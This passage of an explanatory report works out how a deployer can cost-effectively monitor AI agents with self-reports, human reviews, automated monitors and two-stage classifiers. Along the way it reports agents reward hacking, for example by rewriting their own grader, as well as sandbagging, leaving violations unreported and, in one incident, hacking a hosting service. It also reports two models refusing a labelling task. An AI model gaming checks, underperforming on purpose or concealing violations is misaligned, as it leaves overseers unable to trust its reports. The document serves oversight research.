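| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The risk scores in this model came from a real language model, and the paper's author labelled which actions were dangerous. The fatigue curve was assumed, not measured, and the rise and fall in safety follows from it. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer never misses anything, which is generous.

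Anthropic's testers provide some of the missing evidence. Their drop from 17% to 5% supports the idea that performance falls as cases pile up, but they started far below the model's 100%. The study also had only one dangerous command per session, so it can't show which setting would be safest for a real team.

### What the remedies cost

A deployer can measure its reviewers' recall by planting transcripts that contain known violations, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Reading 50 planted cases costs $500, and writing them takes additional time. If reviewers spot 35, the best estimate of recall is 70%, with a 95% range of about 55% to 82%. A cautious deployer would use the lower figure and read 544 clean cases instead of 427 to bound the violation rate at 1%. If reviewers spotted 70% of 200 planted cases, the range would narrow to about 63% to 76%, and the reading would cost $2,000.

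Planted cases can also make reviewers more attentive. Many countries require airports to use a system that adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners when they spot one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 32 students who searched for rare letters among similar shapes. Planted targets with feedback raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another of their experiments, planting only one of two target letters did not improve detection of the other. Planting cases of missing approvals may therefore not help reviewers notice leaked client data.

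The students saw one planted case for every three real ones. If the invented deployer copied that ratio, 1,250 of its 5,000 reviews would be of planted cases. At the students' detection rates, the remaining random reviews would catch about 28 real violations, compared with 34 if the deployer planted none. It would do much better to plant a few dozen cases a month to measure recall.

The second remedy is to have two people read each case independently. If each spots 70% of violations and their misses are unrelated, at least one of them spots 91%. To bound the violation rate at 1 in 10,000, the deployer would need 32,919 cases at $20 each, or $658,380, compared with $427,950 for single readings. When the goal is to estimate a rate, money is therefore better spent on reading more cases than on second readings.

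Second readers make more sense for the 100 tasks in the previous section that could each do $100,000 of damage. The deployer already reviews all of those, and reading them again costs only $1,000. Two readers will still miss some of the same violations. If a fifth of violations are impossible for any reader to recognise, and each reader spots 87.5% of the rest, one reader catches 70% of all violations and two catch only 79%.

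Experiments with two readers give mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. Pairing searchers did not help. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback did, and they also caused more false alarms. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

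The third remedy is to limit how many transcripts a reviewer reads each day. At ten minutes a case, a reviewer can read 48 in an eight-hour day. With a limit of 25, the reading takes just over four hours. If reviewers have other useful work for the rest of the day, each review still costs about $10. If the deployer has to pay them $480 for the full day anyway, each review costs $19.20, and the monthly budget buys about 2,600 reviews instead of 5,000. Recall would then have to nearly double, for example from 40% to 77%, for the smaller sample to catch as many violations.

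Nobody has established the right limit for reading transcripts, so a deployer would have to find its own by comparing how many planted cases reviewers spot early and late in the day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also suggests watching how acceptance rates change as people tire, and rotating reviewers between tasks. It recommends that nobody review work they benefit from approving. Under that rule, the bank's sales team could not check the agents that approve new clients.

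## How can a few careful reviews correct many cheap reports?

Even with perfect reviewers, the invented deployer can afford to have only 5,000 of its 100,000 monthly tasks reviewed. The model reports on all 100,000 for free, but its reports give an estimated violation rate of 1.6% when the true rate is 1%. In double sampling, the deployer collects the model's reports on every task, has people review a random subset, and uses that subset to estimate how far off the reports are.

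Suppose reviewers read 5,000 random tasks. On average, a sample of this size includes about 80 tasks in which the model reported a violation, but this one happens to include 100. Those tasks are far more likely to actually contain a violation than tasks without a report, so the reviewers find 58 violations instead of the expected 50, for an estimated rate of 1.16%.

The deployer can tell that this figure is probably too high, because reported tasks make up 2% of the sample but only 1.59% of the month's tasks. In the sample, 38% of the reported tasks and 0.4% of the silent ones contained a violation. Applying those rates to the month's 1,590 reported and 98,410 silent tasks brings the estimate back to 1.0%.

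### From family budgets to AI predictions

The method began in 1937, when Milton Friedman and Sidney Wilcox asked the statistician Jerzy Neyman how to divide a survey's budget between long interviews about what families spent and quick questions about their income. Neyman had no answer then but published one in 1938. In *Note on the double sampling method*, Kono (1950) credits that paper with the first theory of double sampling in which the cheap measurement sorts people into groups.

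In Neyman's examples, the better method depended on how much more an interview cost than a quick question. He compared methods by variance, which is the average squared error of an estimate that is right on average over many samples. When an interview cost four times as much, double sampling had a variance about 6% higher than spending everything on interviews. When it cost 40 times as much, double sampling was better, and spending everything on interviews had a variance more than 46% higher.

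Neyman estimated averages, such as the amount a family spends on food, while a deployer wants to know how often something happens. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem of estimating frequencies to a 1970 paper in which Tenenbein applied an unreliable yes-or-no classifier to a large sample and an exact one to part of it.

Prediction-powered inference is a recent method related to double sampling, in which the cheap measurement is a prediction from a machine-learning model. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) average the predictions over a large dataset, then subtract the predictions' average error, estimated from a small set of trusted measurements. They call the measure of prediction error the "rectifier". They acknowledge that, for a simple average, their method is what survey statisticians call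 the difference estimator. It also handles medians and regressions, and it makes no assumptions about how the model produces its predictions.

For the deployer, the formula is:

Estimated rate = share reported in the whole month − (share reported in the sample − share of violations in the sample)

In the sample with 100 reported tasks, this gives 1.59% − (2.00% − 1.16%), or 0.75%. The formula overcorrects because it counts each extra report as one extra violation, although only 38% of reports are right. Over many samples the errors would average out, but each estimate would be less precise than if the deployer had ignored the reports.

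*PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight on the predictions. A weight of 0 removes them from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. The best weight for the invented self-reports is about 0.37, which is the difference between the 38% and 0.4% chances of a violation. With that weight, the same sample gives an estimate of 1.16% − 0.37 × (2.00% − 1.59%), or about 1.0%. A poorly chosen weight makes the estimate less precise, but *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any weight fixed in advance leaves it unbiased, even if the predictions are biased.

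### What a cheap report is worth

How much the reports help depends on r, the correlation between the report and the reviewer's verdict. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The report accounts for a share r² of the variation between tasks, and the deployer can average this part over all N tasks that have a report. The other part, 1 − r², shows up only in the n tasks that people review. With the best weight:

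Variance of the estimate is proportional to (1 − r²)/n + r²/N

If reports are free and plentiful, the second term almost disappears. The reports then multiply the effective number of reviews by 1/(1 − r²). The four cells of the running example's table give the correlation:

r = (600 × 98,010 − 990 × 400) ÷ √(1,590 × 98,410 × 1,000 × 99,000) ≈ 0.47

That makes r² about 0.22, and 1/(1 − 0.22) is about 1.28, so the free self-reports add only as much precision as about 28% more reviews would. With them, the 5,000 reviews become as precise as about 6,400, and the extra 1,400 reviews would have cost the deployer $14,000. The gain is small even though the reports flag 60% of violations, because the false alarms and the 400 violations that the model doesn't report leave most of the variation unexplained.

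An automated monitor costs money for every transcript it reads, so the deployer has to decide how many readings to buy for each review. One more review lowers the variance by about (1 − r²)/n², and one more reading lowers it by about r²/N². At the best split, the last dollar spent on either has the same effect:

(1 − r²) ÷ (n² × review cost) = r² ÷ (N² × report cost)

Solving for the ratio gives:

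N/n = √( [r² ÷ (1 − r²)] × [review cost ÷ report cost] )

Suppose the monitor's verdicts have the same 0.47 correlation with the reviewers' and cost 9 cents each, roughly the earlier estimate for having a language model read a long transcript. The deployer should buy about 5.6 monitor readings per human review. Its $50,000 would pay for about 4,760 reviews and 26,700 readings, which together would give an estimate as precise as 5,800 reviews alone. If it ran the monitor on all 100,000 tasks, it could afford only 4,100 reviews, and the estimate would be as precise as about 5,200 reviews alone. A deployer that only wants to measure its violation rate should therefore leave most transcripts unmonitored. If readings cost a cent each, the best ratio rises to about 17 readings per review.

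With a correlation of 0.47, the monitor improves the estimate only if a reading costs less than about 62 cents, or 6% of the price of a review. With a correlation of 0.8, the limit would be $2.50.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent rule for evaluating AI systems with a cheap "weak rater", such as a language model, and an expensive "strong rater", such as a person. The rule uses the weak rater's scores without weighting them. If the weak rater's average squared error is too large compared with the variance of the strong rater's scores, the deployer should pay for the strong rater every time.

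The self-reports in the invented example fail this test even though they are free. The model's yes-or-no report is wrong in 1,390 of the 100,000 tasks, while a program that always answered "no violation" would be wrong in only 1,000. The reports become useful once the deployer replaces each "yes" with a 38% chance of a violation and each "no" with a 0.4% chance. A deployer should try converting a cheap check's answers into probabilities before rejecting it as too inaccurate.

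Some deployers don't need an exact rate. The bank's managers may want to know only whether violations are closer to 1% or to 2% of tasks before they give the agents more work. Ham and colleagues designed a method for such questions that decides item by item whether to consult an AI judge, a person or both, and stops once the evidence is strong enough. In one simulated setting, it cost up to 36% less than the cheaper of using only people or only AI as the price of human review varied, and up to 39% less as the testing requirements grew stricter. The method behaved almost like using people alone when human review was cheap, and almost like using AI alone when human review was very expensive.

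### Dividing the reviews by what the model reported

The 28% gain assumes that the deployer picks tasks for review without looking at the reports. The deployer can do better by sampling reported and silent tasks at different rates. When every review costs the same, Neyman allocation sets each group's number of reviews in proportion to the group's size times its standard deviation, a measure of how much tasks within the group differ.

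The rule is named after Neyman, who published it in 1934, but A. A. Tschuprow had derived it in 1923. Fienberg and Tanur reprint Neyman's 1952 note acknowledging this in *Reconsidering the Fundamental Contributions of Fisher and Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling* (1996). They argue that Neyman's version had more influence because he showed how to use it in real surveys.

If a share p of a group's tasks contain a violation, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). It is largest at p = 50%, when a reviewer's verdict is hardest to predict, and close to zero when nearly every task is clean.

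| | Tasks | Share with a violation | Standard deviation | Tasks × standard deviation | Share of reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model reports a violation | 1,590 | 37.7% | 0.485 | 771 | 11% |
| Model reports nothing | 98,410 | 0.41% | 0.064 | 6,261 | 89% |

About 11% of the reviews should go to reported tasks and 89% to silent ones, or 548 and 4,452 out of 5,000. Most reviews go to the silent group because it is 62 times as large, but a reported task is more than seven times as likely to get a review as a silent one.

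The reviewers would find about 207 violations among the reported tasks and 18 among the silent ones. Dividing 225 by 5,000 would give a rate of 4.5%, because the sample contains far too many reported tasks. The deployer has to weight each group by its true size:

(207 ÷ 548) × 1.59% + (18 ÷ 4,452) × 98.41% ≈ 1.0%

The next table compares the four ways of using 5,000 reviews.

| Method | 95% margin of error | Equivalent number of random reviews without reports |
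|---|---:|---:|
| Random sample, ignoring the reports | ±0.28 points | 5,000 |
| Random sample, reports at full weight | ±0.33 points | 3,570 |
| Random sample, reports at the best weight | ±0.24 points | 6,410 |
| Neyman allocation | ±0.19 points | 10,000 |

Neyman allocation roughly doubles the effective sample size. A deployer that accepts a margin of 0.28 points could get it from about 2,500 reviews and save half its budget.

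The gain depends on how much the model admits. As before, the next table keeps the base rate and the false-positive rate at 1%.

| Share of violations admitted | Best share of reviews for reported tasks | Worth of 5,000 reviews, random sample with best weight | Worth of 5,000 reviews, Neyman allocation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 6% | 5,350 | 6,350 |
| 60% | 11% | 6,410 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 23% | 8,660 | 29,800 |

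Even the best allocation adds little if the model admits only 30% of its violations, as some agents did in their final reports, but the same 5,000 reviews are worth almost 30,000 if it admits 90%. Training a model to confess could therefore save a deployer many reviews, provided false alarms did not also increase.

The best split, known as Neyman allocation, depends on how common violations are in each group, which is what the deployer wants to measure. For this reason, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider it generally infeasible for monitoring deployed models. They instead assign reviews to each group in proportion to its size, then use a risk score to choose cases within the group.

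In the running example, a rough guess works nearly as well as the exact answer. If the deployer gave reported tasks anywhere between 5% and 20% of the reviews, 5,000 reviews would be worth at least 9,300. Last month's reviews or a small pilot should be enough to choose a share in that range. With an equal split, the 5,000 reviews would be worth only about 6,200.

Choosing cases by a misleading risk score can be less efficient than choosing them at random. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro found that using the risk score alone was 0.92 times as efficient as random sampling, while combining the score with groups was 1.65 times as efficient. On a set of handwritten digits where the classifier made errors in about 1% of cases, the combined method was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. But on another set of digits, the risk score alone did better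 than the combined method.

Pinterest uses this kind of sampling every day to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking its rules, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Riskier and more widely viewed items are more likely to enter the sample, so the calculation gives them less weight. Every item has some chance of selection, including new content without a risk score. The system has run for over a year, but Pinterest keeps the rates for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders cannot check them.

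Pinterest uses a language model to label the sampled items, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Before using the model for a policy, Pinterest compares its labels with the majority verdict of three people. Pinterest also found that its estimated violation rates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a company that relied on user reports to track its violation rate could easily have missed changes.

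With a more detailed cheap check, a deployer can vary the review rate from task to task. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* derives a best policy in which the chance of a human rating rises with the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error on that item, and people rate every item above a certain level of uncertainty. Neyman allocation applies the same principle to two groups. The extra detail helps most when some items are much harder for the cheap rater than others.

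*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several cheap predictors with different prices. The method chooses which predictors to run on each item and sets the probability that a person labels it. One test used a smaller and a larger language model to check AI-written hospital summaries against patient records. Across the tests, the method could give narrower margins of error than relying on one predictor, though the gain varied with prices and budgets. The budget excludes the fully labelled cases needed to set up the method, so a deployer who has none would save less.

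### Measuring and catching need different reviews

Reviewing all 1,590 reported tasks catches 600 violations, as before. The same number of reviews among the silent tasks would find about six.

If the deployer instead wants to use the 1,590 reviews to measure the violation rate, it can use Neyman allocation and review 174 reported tasks and 1,416 tasks without a report. The reviewers find only about 72 violations, but the deployer learns the overall rate to within about 0.35 percentage points. The plan that caught 600 violations would have caught the same number whether the true total was 700 or 7,000, so it can't be used to estimate the rate.

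The value of reviewing a task to catch violations is proportional to its chance of containing one, which is about 93 times higher for a reported task. For measuring how many violations there are, a review's value depends on how uncertain the verdict is. If every task in a group were certain to contain a violation, reviewing that group would be the best way to catch violations but would add nothing to the measurement, because the deployer could count them without reading any of the tasks.

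With the full $50,000, the two aims conflict much less. The earlier plan of reading every reported task and 3,410 random silent ones catches about 614 violations and gives a margin of about 0.21 points. Neyman allocation narrows the margin to 0.19 points but catches only 225 violations. Accepting a margin about 0.02 points wider to catch almost 400 more violations is clearly worthwhile.

This works because the model reports so few tasks. At the 5% false-positive rate considered earlier, it would report so many that reading them would use up the money for finding what it had missed.

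### When the correction fails

The method requires people to select tasks at random within each group. If they review only tasks the model reported, the model will appear to admit 100% of its violations. Statisticians call this verification bias, and Ham and colleagues cite a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on how to correct for it. Letting reviewers pick unreported tasks that look suspicious causes a similar problem. They may catch more violations, but the deployer won't know how likely each task was to be selected, so it can't weight the results and should leave those tasks out of the estimate.

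The reviews also have to be accurate, because the calculation treats every verdict as correct. Suppose reviewers recognise 70% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of clean tasks, as in an earlier example. They would flag about 1.3% of the silent tasks, so the deployer would estimate that the model had hidden about 1,260 violations when the true number was 400. Almost all of the excess comes from false alarms. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when only 0.1% of views break a rule and the false-positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the apparent violations are false. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to correct for false positives once their rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured violation rate.

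The deployer should also avoid tuning a monitor on the transcripts it uses to measure the monitor's errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues assume that the prediction rule, here the monitor, is independent of the data in the calculation. A monitor adjusted until it agrees with 5,000 reviewed transcripts will probably make mistakes more often on the other 95,000, which would make the correction too small. The deployer can set aside some reviewed transcripts for tuning and use the rest for the estimate.

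A small sample can also make it hard to choose a reliable weight. With 299 random reviews, only about five would be of reported tasks, and about two of those would contain a violation, which is too few. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows, in a simplified mathematical setting, that choosing the weight from the data adds error to the estimate. The predictions therefore help only above a minimum sample size, and if they are uncorrelated with the truth, the corrected estimate is always less precise than one from reviews alone.

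Neyman allocation can also give false confidence when the sample is small. With a budget of 500 reviews, about 445 would go to silent tasks, and there is a 16% chance that none of the reviewed silent tasks would contain a violation. The usual formula would then give zero for both the estimated violation rate among silent tasks and its margin of error. The rule of three is safer because, after 445 clean reviews, it gives an upper limit of about 0.7% for the violation rate, or more than 650 violations among the silent tasks.

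Finally, the relationship between reports and violations has to be the same in the reviewed tasks as in the tasks whose reports are being corrected. Suppose the deployer stops reviewing after the first month and keeps using its old results, which put violations at 38% of reported tasks and 0.4% of unreported ones. A model update then doubles the number of violations to 2,000 and halves the share of violations that the model reports, to 30%. The model now reports 1,580 tasks instead of 1,590, so the old calculation still gives a violation rate of 1.0%, although the true rate is 2.0%.

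Fresh random reviews would reveal the change. With the same allocation, 4,452 reviews of silent tasks would find about 63 violations instead of 18. That allocation would no longer be the best one, but the new estimate would still be unbiased. The deployer can therefore use last month's results to decide which tasks to review, as long as it estimates this month's rate from this month's reviews.

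## When should a cheap warning trigger a costlier check?

A deployer has to decide which warnings justify a more expensive check. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved the core of this problem in 1933 by working out how best to choose between two explanations of the same evidence. Their answer uses the likelihood ratio, which here is how often a piece of evidence appears in tasks with a violation divided by how often it appears in clean tasks. In the running example, this ratio is 60 for an admission and about 0.4 for silence.

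According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the cases with the highest likelihood ratios maximizes recall for a given false-positive rate. If a deployer reviews a task with a ratio of 2 and skips one with a ratio of 10, swapping them costs no more and makes a catch more likely. The deployer can repeat such swaps until it reviews only the tasks with the highest ratios. If the money runs out partway through a group of tasks with the same ratio, the deployer can pick among them at random, as it did earlier with the silent tasks.

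The lemma assumes that the deployer knows the ratios. In practice it has to estimate them from past reviews.

### Where to draw the line

The ranking gives the order of the checks but doesn't show where to stop. A check is worth buying if the harm it should prevent, on average, exceeds its price:

Chance of a violation × harm prevented by catching it > price of the check

If catching a violation saves $1,000 and a review costs $10, a task is worth reviewing when it has more than a 1% chance of containing a violation. The likelihood ratio needed to reach that chance depends on how common violations are to begin with:

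Likelihood ratio needed = odds at the lowest worthwhile chance ÷ odds at the base rate

| Base rate | Harm prevented | Price of the next check | Lowest worthwhile chance | Likelihood ratio needed | Worth escalating |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1% | $1,000 | $10 | 1% | 1 | Admissions only |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $10 | 1% | 10 | Admissions only |
| 1% | $10,000 | $10 | 0.1% | 0.1 | Every task |
| 1% | $1,000 | $100 | 10% | 11 | Admissions only |
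| 1% | $100,000 | $40,000 | 40% | 66 | Nothing yet |

The last row shows why a mid-priced check is useful. After an admission, the chance of a violation is 38%, which is not quite enough to justify a $40,000 forensic audit, even with $100,000 at stake. A $10 review settles whether the violation is real. If it is, the audit is worth buying, and if it isn't, the deployer has spent $10 instead of $40,000.

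When tasks differ in how much harm they could do, the deployer should rank them by expected harm prevented per dollar instead of by suspicion alone. In the earlier breakdown by possible harm, 100 tasks could each do $100,000 of damage. Even if the model reports nothing, reviewing one of these prevents about $400 of harm on average, so people should read all of them. Another 90,000 tasks could do at most $10 of damage each, so a $10 review can't pay for itself even if the model admits a violation. The deployer might still read a few to learn what is going wrong.

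Harm counts in this calculation only if catching the mistake can still prevent it. If the bank can recover half of a mistaken payment when it finds the mistake within a day, but nothing after a week, a fast review is worth more than a slow one at the same price.

### Combining two cheap checks

The deployer can also combine evidence from two checks by multiplying their likelihood ratios, provided the checks make their mistakes independently. Suppose it adds an automated monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, so a flag has a ratio of 16. An admission and a flag together then have a ratio of 960.

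| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Violations | Clean tasks | Chance of a violation | Review cost per violation found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Admission and monitor flag | 960 | 480 | 50 | 91% | $11 |
| Admission only | 13 | 120 | 940 | 11% | $88 |
| Monitor flag only | 6.5 | 320 | 4,900 | 6% | $163 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 80 | 93,110 | 0.09% | $11,650 |

At the earlier price of 9 cents a transcript, the monitor costs $9,000 a month, which leaves enough for 4,100 reviews. Working down the list, reviewers read all the admitted tasks and about half of those that only the monitor flagged, and they catch about 754 violations. Without the monitor, they could do 900 more reviews on the same budget but would catch only about 614 violations, so the monitor is worth its cost.

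The gain would be smaller if the monitor mostly flagged violations the model had already reported, which is likely if the monitor reads the same reasoning text. If it flagged all 600 reported violations and only 200 of the other 400, the total would fall to about 700.

Reviewing only the highest-ranked tasks also means that nobody reads the 93,190 tasks with no warning. If the deployer moved 300 reviews to a random sample of those tasks, it would catch about 18 fewer violations, a modest loss in exchange for a rough estimate of how many violations those tasks contain.

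### What a two-stage classifier costs

The costlier check can also be automated. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the compute needed to detect jailbreaks aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small classifier screens every exchange, meaning a user's prompt together with the model's reply, and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier that uses about three times as much compute.

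A flag from the screening classifier led only to a check by a larger classifier, not to a refused request, so the researchers could accept more false alarms. They set the threshold to flag the vast majority of known harmful examples, and about 10% of all traffic then went on to the larger classifier.

In an earlier study of reusing a model's activations, Cunningham and colleagues gave the formula for the cost of such a pair:

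Total cost = cost of the screen + share passed on × cost of the expensive check

If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the screen costs about 0.33 and the escalated traffic adds 0.10. Together they cost about 43% as much as running the larger classifier on every exchange. The screen accounts for about 77% of that cost (0.33 of 0.43), the same share the 2026 paper reports.

The paper's other figures imply a smaller saving. According to the paper, the pair costs 5.4 times less than an older single classifier, and the updated larger classifier alone would have cost three times less than the older one. The pair therefore costs 56% as much as the larger classifier, not 43%. All these figures are approximate, so a deployer copying this design should probably expect to save about half.

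When the screen accounts for 77% of the cost, making it cheaper saves far more than escalating less traffic. Escalating 5% of traffic instead of 10% would lower the total cost only from 43% to 38%, and could let more harmful exchanges through.

Anthropic's later version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe that runs on the protected model's activations and takes almost no compute. Anthropic tested the system in a month-long shadow deployment ending on January 1, 2026, scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the verdicts. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

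| System | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | Share of real traffic flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading whole exchanges | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

An earlier published version of these classifiers added about 23% to the cost of running the protected model. If the previous generation in the table added about the same, the probe-first system would add less than 1%. It also held up best of the four systems under red-teaming.

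Of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe escalated about 5,500 to the larger classifier, which dismissed about 99% of them and left about 50 flagged. Having people review those 50 would cost $500. Without the classifier, they would have to review all 5,500, which would cost $55,000, more than the entire hypothetical budget.

Such a low flag rate makes sense when nearly all users are harmless and a flag means refusing a customer's request. It would be a poor target for the invented deployer, whose agents break a rule in 1% of tasks. Flagging 0.05% of tasks would catch at most 5% of those violations, even if every flag were right.

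### When the pair beats the expensive check alone

In the earlier study, Cunningham and colleagues often found a range of settings in which a screen followed by an expensive classifier was slightly more accurate than the expensive classifier alone. This held even though a screen can miss violations that the expensive classifier would have caught. They attribute the result to the two classifiers making different mistakes. A lenient screen passes almost every harmful case on to the expensive classifier but removes many harmless cases that it would have wrongly flagged.

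Suppose an expensive monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. In the invented month, it would flag 900 violations and 990 clean tasks. Now suppose a screen first filters the tasks, passing 98% of violations and 20% of clean ones. If the two make mistakes independently, together they flag 882 violations and 198 clean tasks. The deployer misses 18 more violations but saves $8,100 in human reviews, or $450 for each additional miss. Whether that saving is worthwhile depends on the harm, as before. If the expensive monitor costs 9 cents per task, sending it only about a fifth of the tasks also saves about $7,100 in monitoring.

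A cheap warning adds more to a costlier check when the two make different mistakes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that different detectors gave to the same jailbreak attempts. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the small classifier's did. Combining the probe with the larger classifier improved detection substantially, while adding the small classifier, which was more expensive than the probe, gave only modest gains. The probe presumably helped more because it used a different kind of evidence.

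The final system therefore still uses the probe's score after escalation, adding it to the classifier's score with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. This follows the logic of the lemma, which applies to all the evidence together. The scores are on a logarithmic scale, so adding them corresponds to multiplying odds. A deployer could combine a self-report with a reviewer's judgement in the same way, once the reviewer has recorded that judgement.

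### Accepting the cheap verdict at both ends

Anthropic's screen could classify an exchange as harmless but not as harmful. Google DeepMind tested a rule that can do both, using two thresholds, on prompts that might seek help with cyberattacks. Under the rule Kramár and colleagues describe, a prompt counts as harmless if its probe score is at or below the lower threshold, and as an attack if the score is at or above the upper one. Only prompts with scores in between go to a language model, whose verdict is final.

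The probe and the language model together had a lower error rate than either alone when about 8% of prompts went to the language model. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model, so the pair cost roughly 8% as much as running the language model on every prompt. Another setting was at least as accurate as the language model at about a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the savings are much better established than the gain in accuracy.

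Spending more on the second check didn't always help. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model increased the error rate, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending. Deployers should test a costlier model on their own cases before paying for it.

The 8% depends on how the researchers weighted different mistakes. They gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are rare and they wanted to almost never flag an innocent user. They gave little weight to false alarms on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. A bank that cares more about missed violations would give them more weight, which would change its thresholds. Google DeepMind has put probes into its public Gemini products, but the published results for the two-threshold rule come from tests.

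The invented deployment shows why two thresholds make sense. A second opinion is worth paying for only if it could change what the deployer does next. Suppose catching a violation saves $1,000, so that a review is justified when a task has at least a 1% chance of a violation. A task with an admission has a 38% chance of a violation, and the chance would still be 11% if the monitor read the task and raised no flag, so people would review it either way. The deployer should therefore send the 1,590 tasks with admissions straight to reviewers, which saves $143 in monitor readings.

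Silent tasks at the low end could do at most $10 of damage. A monitor flag would raise the chance of a violation to 6%, so a $10 review would prevent about 61 cents of harm. The review isn't worth its cost even after a flag, so here too the monitor's reading doesn't change the decision.

The monitor is worth running on silent tasks that could do $1,000 of damage. Without a monitor reading, none of these tasks is worth reviewing. The monitor flags about 5% of them, and reviewing a flagged task costs $10 and prevents about $61 of harm. Averaged over every task the monitor reads, the gain is about $2.70 per task, and each reading costs 9 cents.

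Both thresholds should also depend on how many cases are waiting for review. If reviewers miss more as cases pile up, as the fatigue model in an earlier section assumes, each extra escalation costs $10 and also makes reviewers more likely to miss problems.

### AI auditors and their false alarms

Jailbreak classifiers look for a narrow kind of content, but a monitor of agents has to judge long records of work. The best public test of such monitors uses transcripts labelled by people. METR (2025) collected 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. Its staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them by hand and found 1,676 with some behaviour of concern and 1,014 without. These behaviours included reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score by exploiting the task instead of doing it, and sandbagging, where an agent deliberately underperforms.

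METR's best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad transcripts at a 5% false-positive rate. Access to the agent's reasoning text was key to detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, probably because reward hacking leaves traces in the code. A customer who can't see raw reasoning could therefore still detect some kinds of cheating.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test with two of the original models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra. At the same 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Every auditor recognised one easy case, in which an agent rewrote the function that graded its work so that every answer would pass.

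Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson kept the original request's wording so that the results would be comparable, and suspect that different wording would have worked. A deployer needs a plan for such refusals, because a program that counts only flags would treat an unlabeled transcript as clean.

The sandbagging results probably overstate how well auditors would detect natural sandbagging. METR found no severe natural cases, so it instructed a model to underperform, then had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the reasoning text. METR warns that these examples are often obvious, and that strong results on them are neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

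A 5% false-positive rate produces few wrong flags in METR's collection, where about 62% of the hand-reviewed transcripts contain a behaviour of concern. An auditor with that rate and 80% recall would correctly flag about 1,340 transcripts and wrongly flag about 50, so 96% of its flags would be right. METR cautions against reading the 62% as a base rate, since it went looking for bad behaviour. In the invented deployment, where violations are much rarer, the same auditor would flag 800 violations and 4,950 clean tasks. Only 14% of its flags would be right, and reviewing them all would cost $57,500.

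Hall and Thompson emphasise this problem of scale. A news summary of their study, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At a 5% false-positive rate, that ratio would imply that 3% to 4% of transcripts contained misbehaviour. If only 0.1% did, a deployer would face more than 60 false alarms for each catch.

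Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested cannot feasibly catch nearly every case of bad behaviour, but look extremely useful for measuring how common it is. Their reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a deployer measuring a rate can subtract the expected false alarms without finding out which flags are false.

As with human reviewers, though, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate matters a great deal when violations are rare. If an auditor has 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 6%, but we assume 5%, we would estimate a violation rate of 2.3% when the true rate is 1%, and 21% when it is 20%.

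Random human reviews would fix the bias, but when violations are rare, the auditor's verdicts add little to those reviews. By the formula in the previous section, at a violation rate of 1%, the verdicts would add about as much precision as 11% more reviews. At a rate of 20%, they would more than double the value of each review. AI auditors are therefore well suited to measuring common failures, such as cutting corners on tests. For rare failures, they are more useful for deciding which transcripts people should read.

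AI auditing can also be expensive. Hall and Thompson describe METR's investigation of an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents was involved in hacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR spent roughly $400,000 on access to AI models that helped it examine about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments. That is about $300 per transcript, the price of 30 human reviews in the invented example, although the money covered much more than one reading of each transcript. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than anyone could read in ten minutes. An investigation like this belongs near the end of a chain of checks, where OpenAI also places its automated investigations.

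### Sorting mammograms by risk

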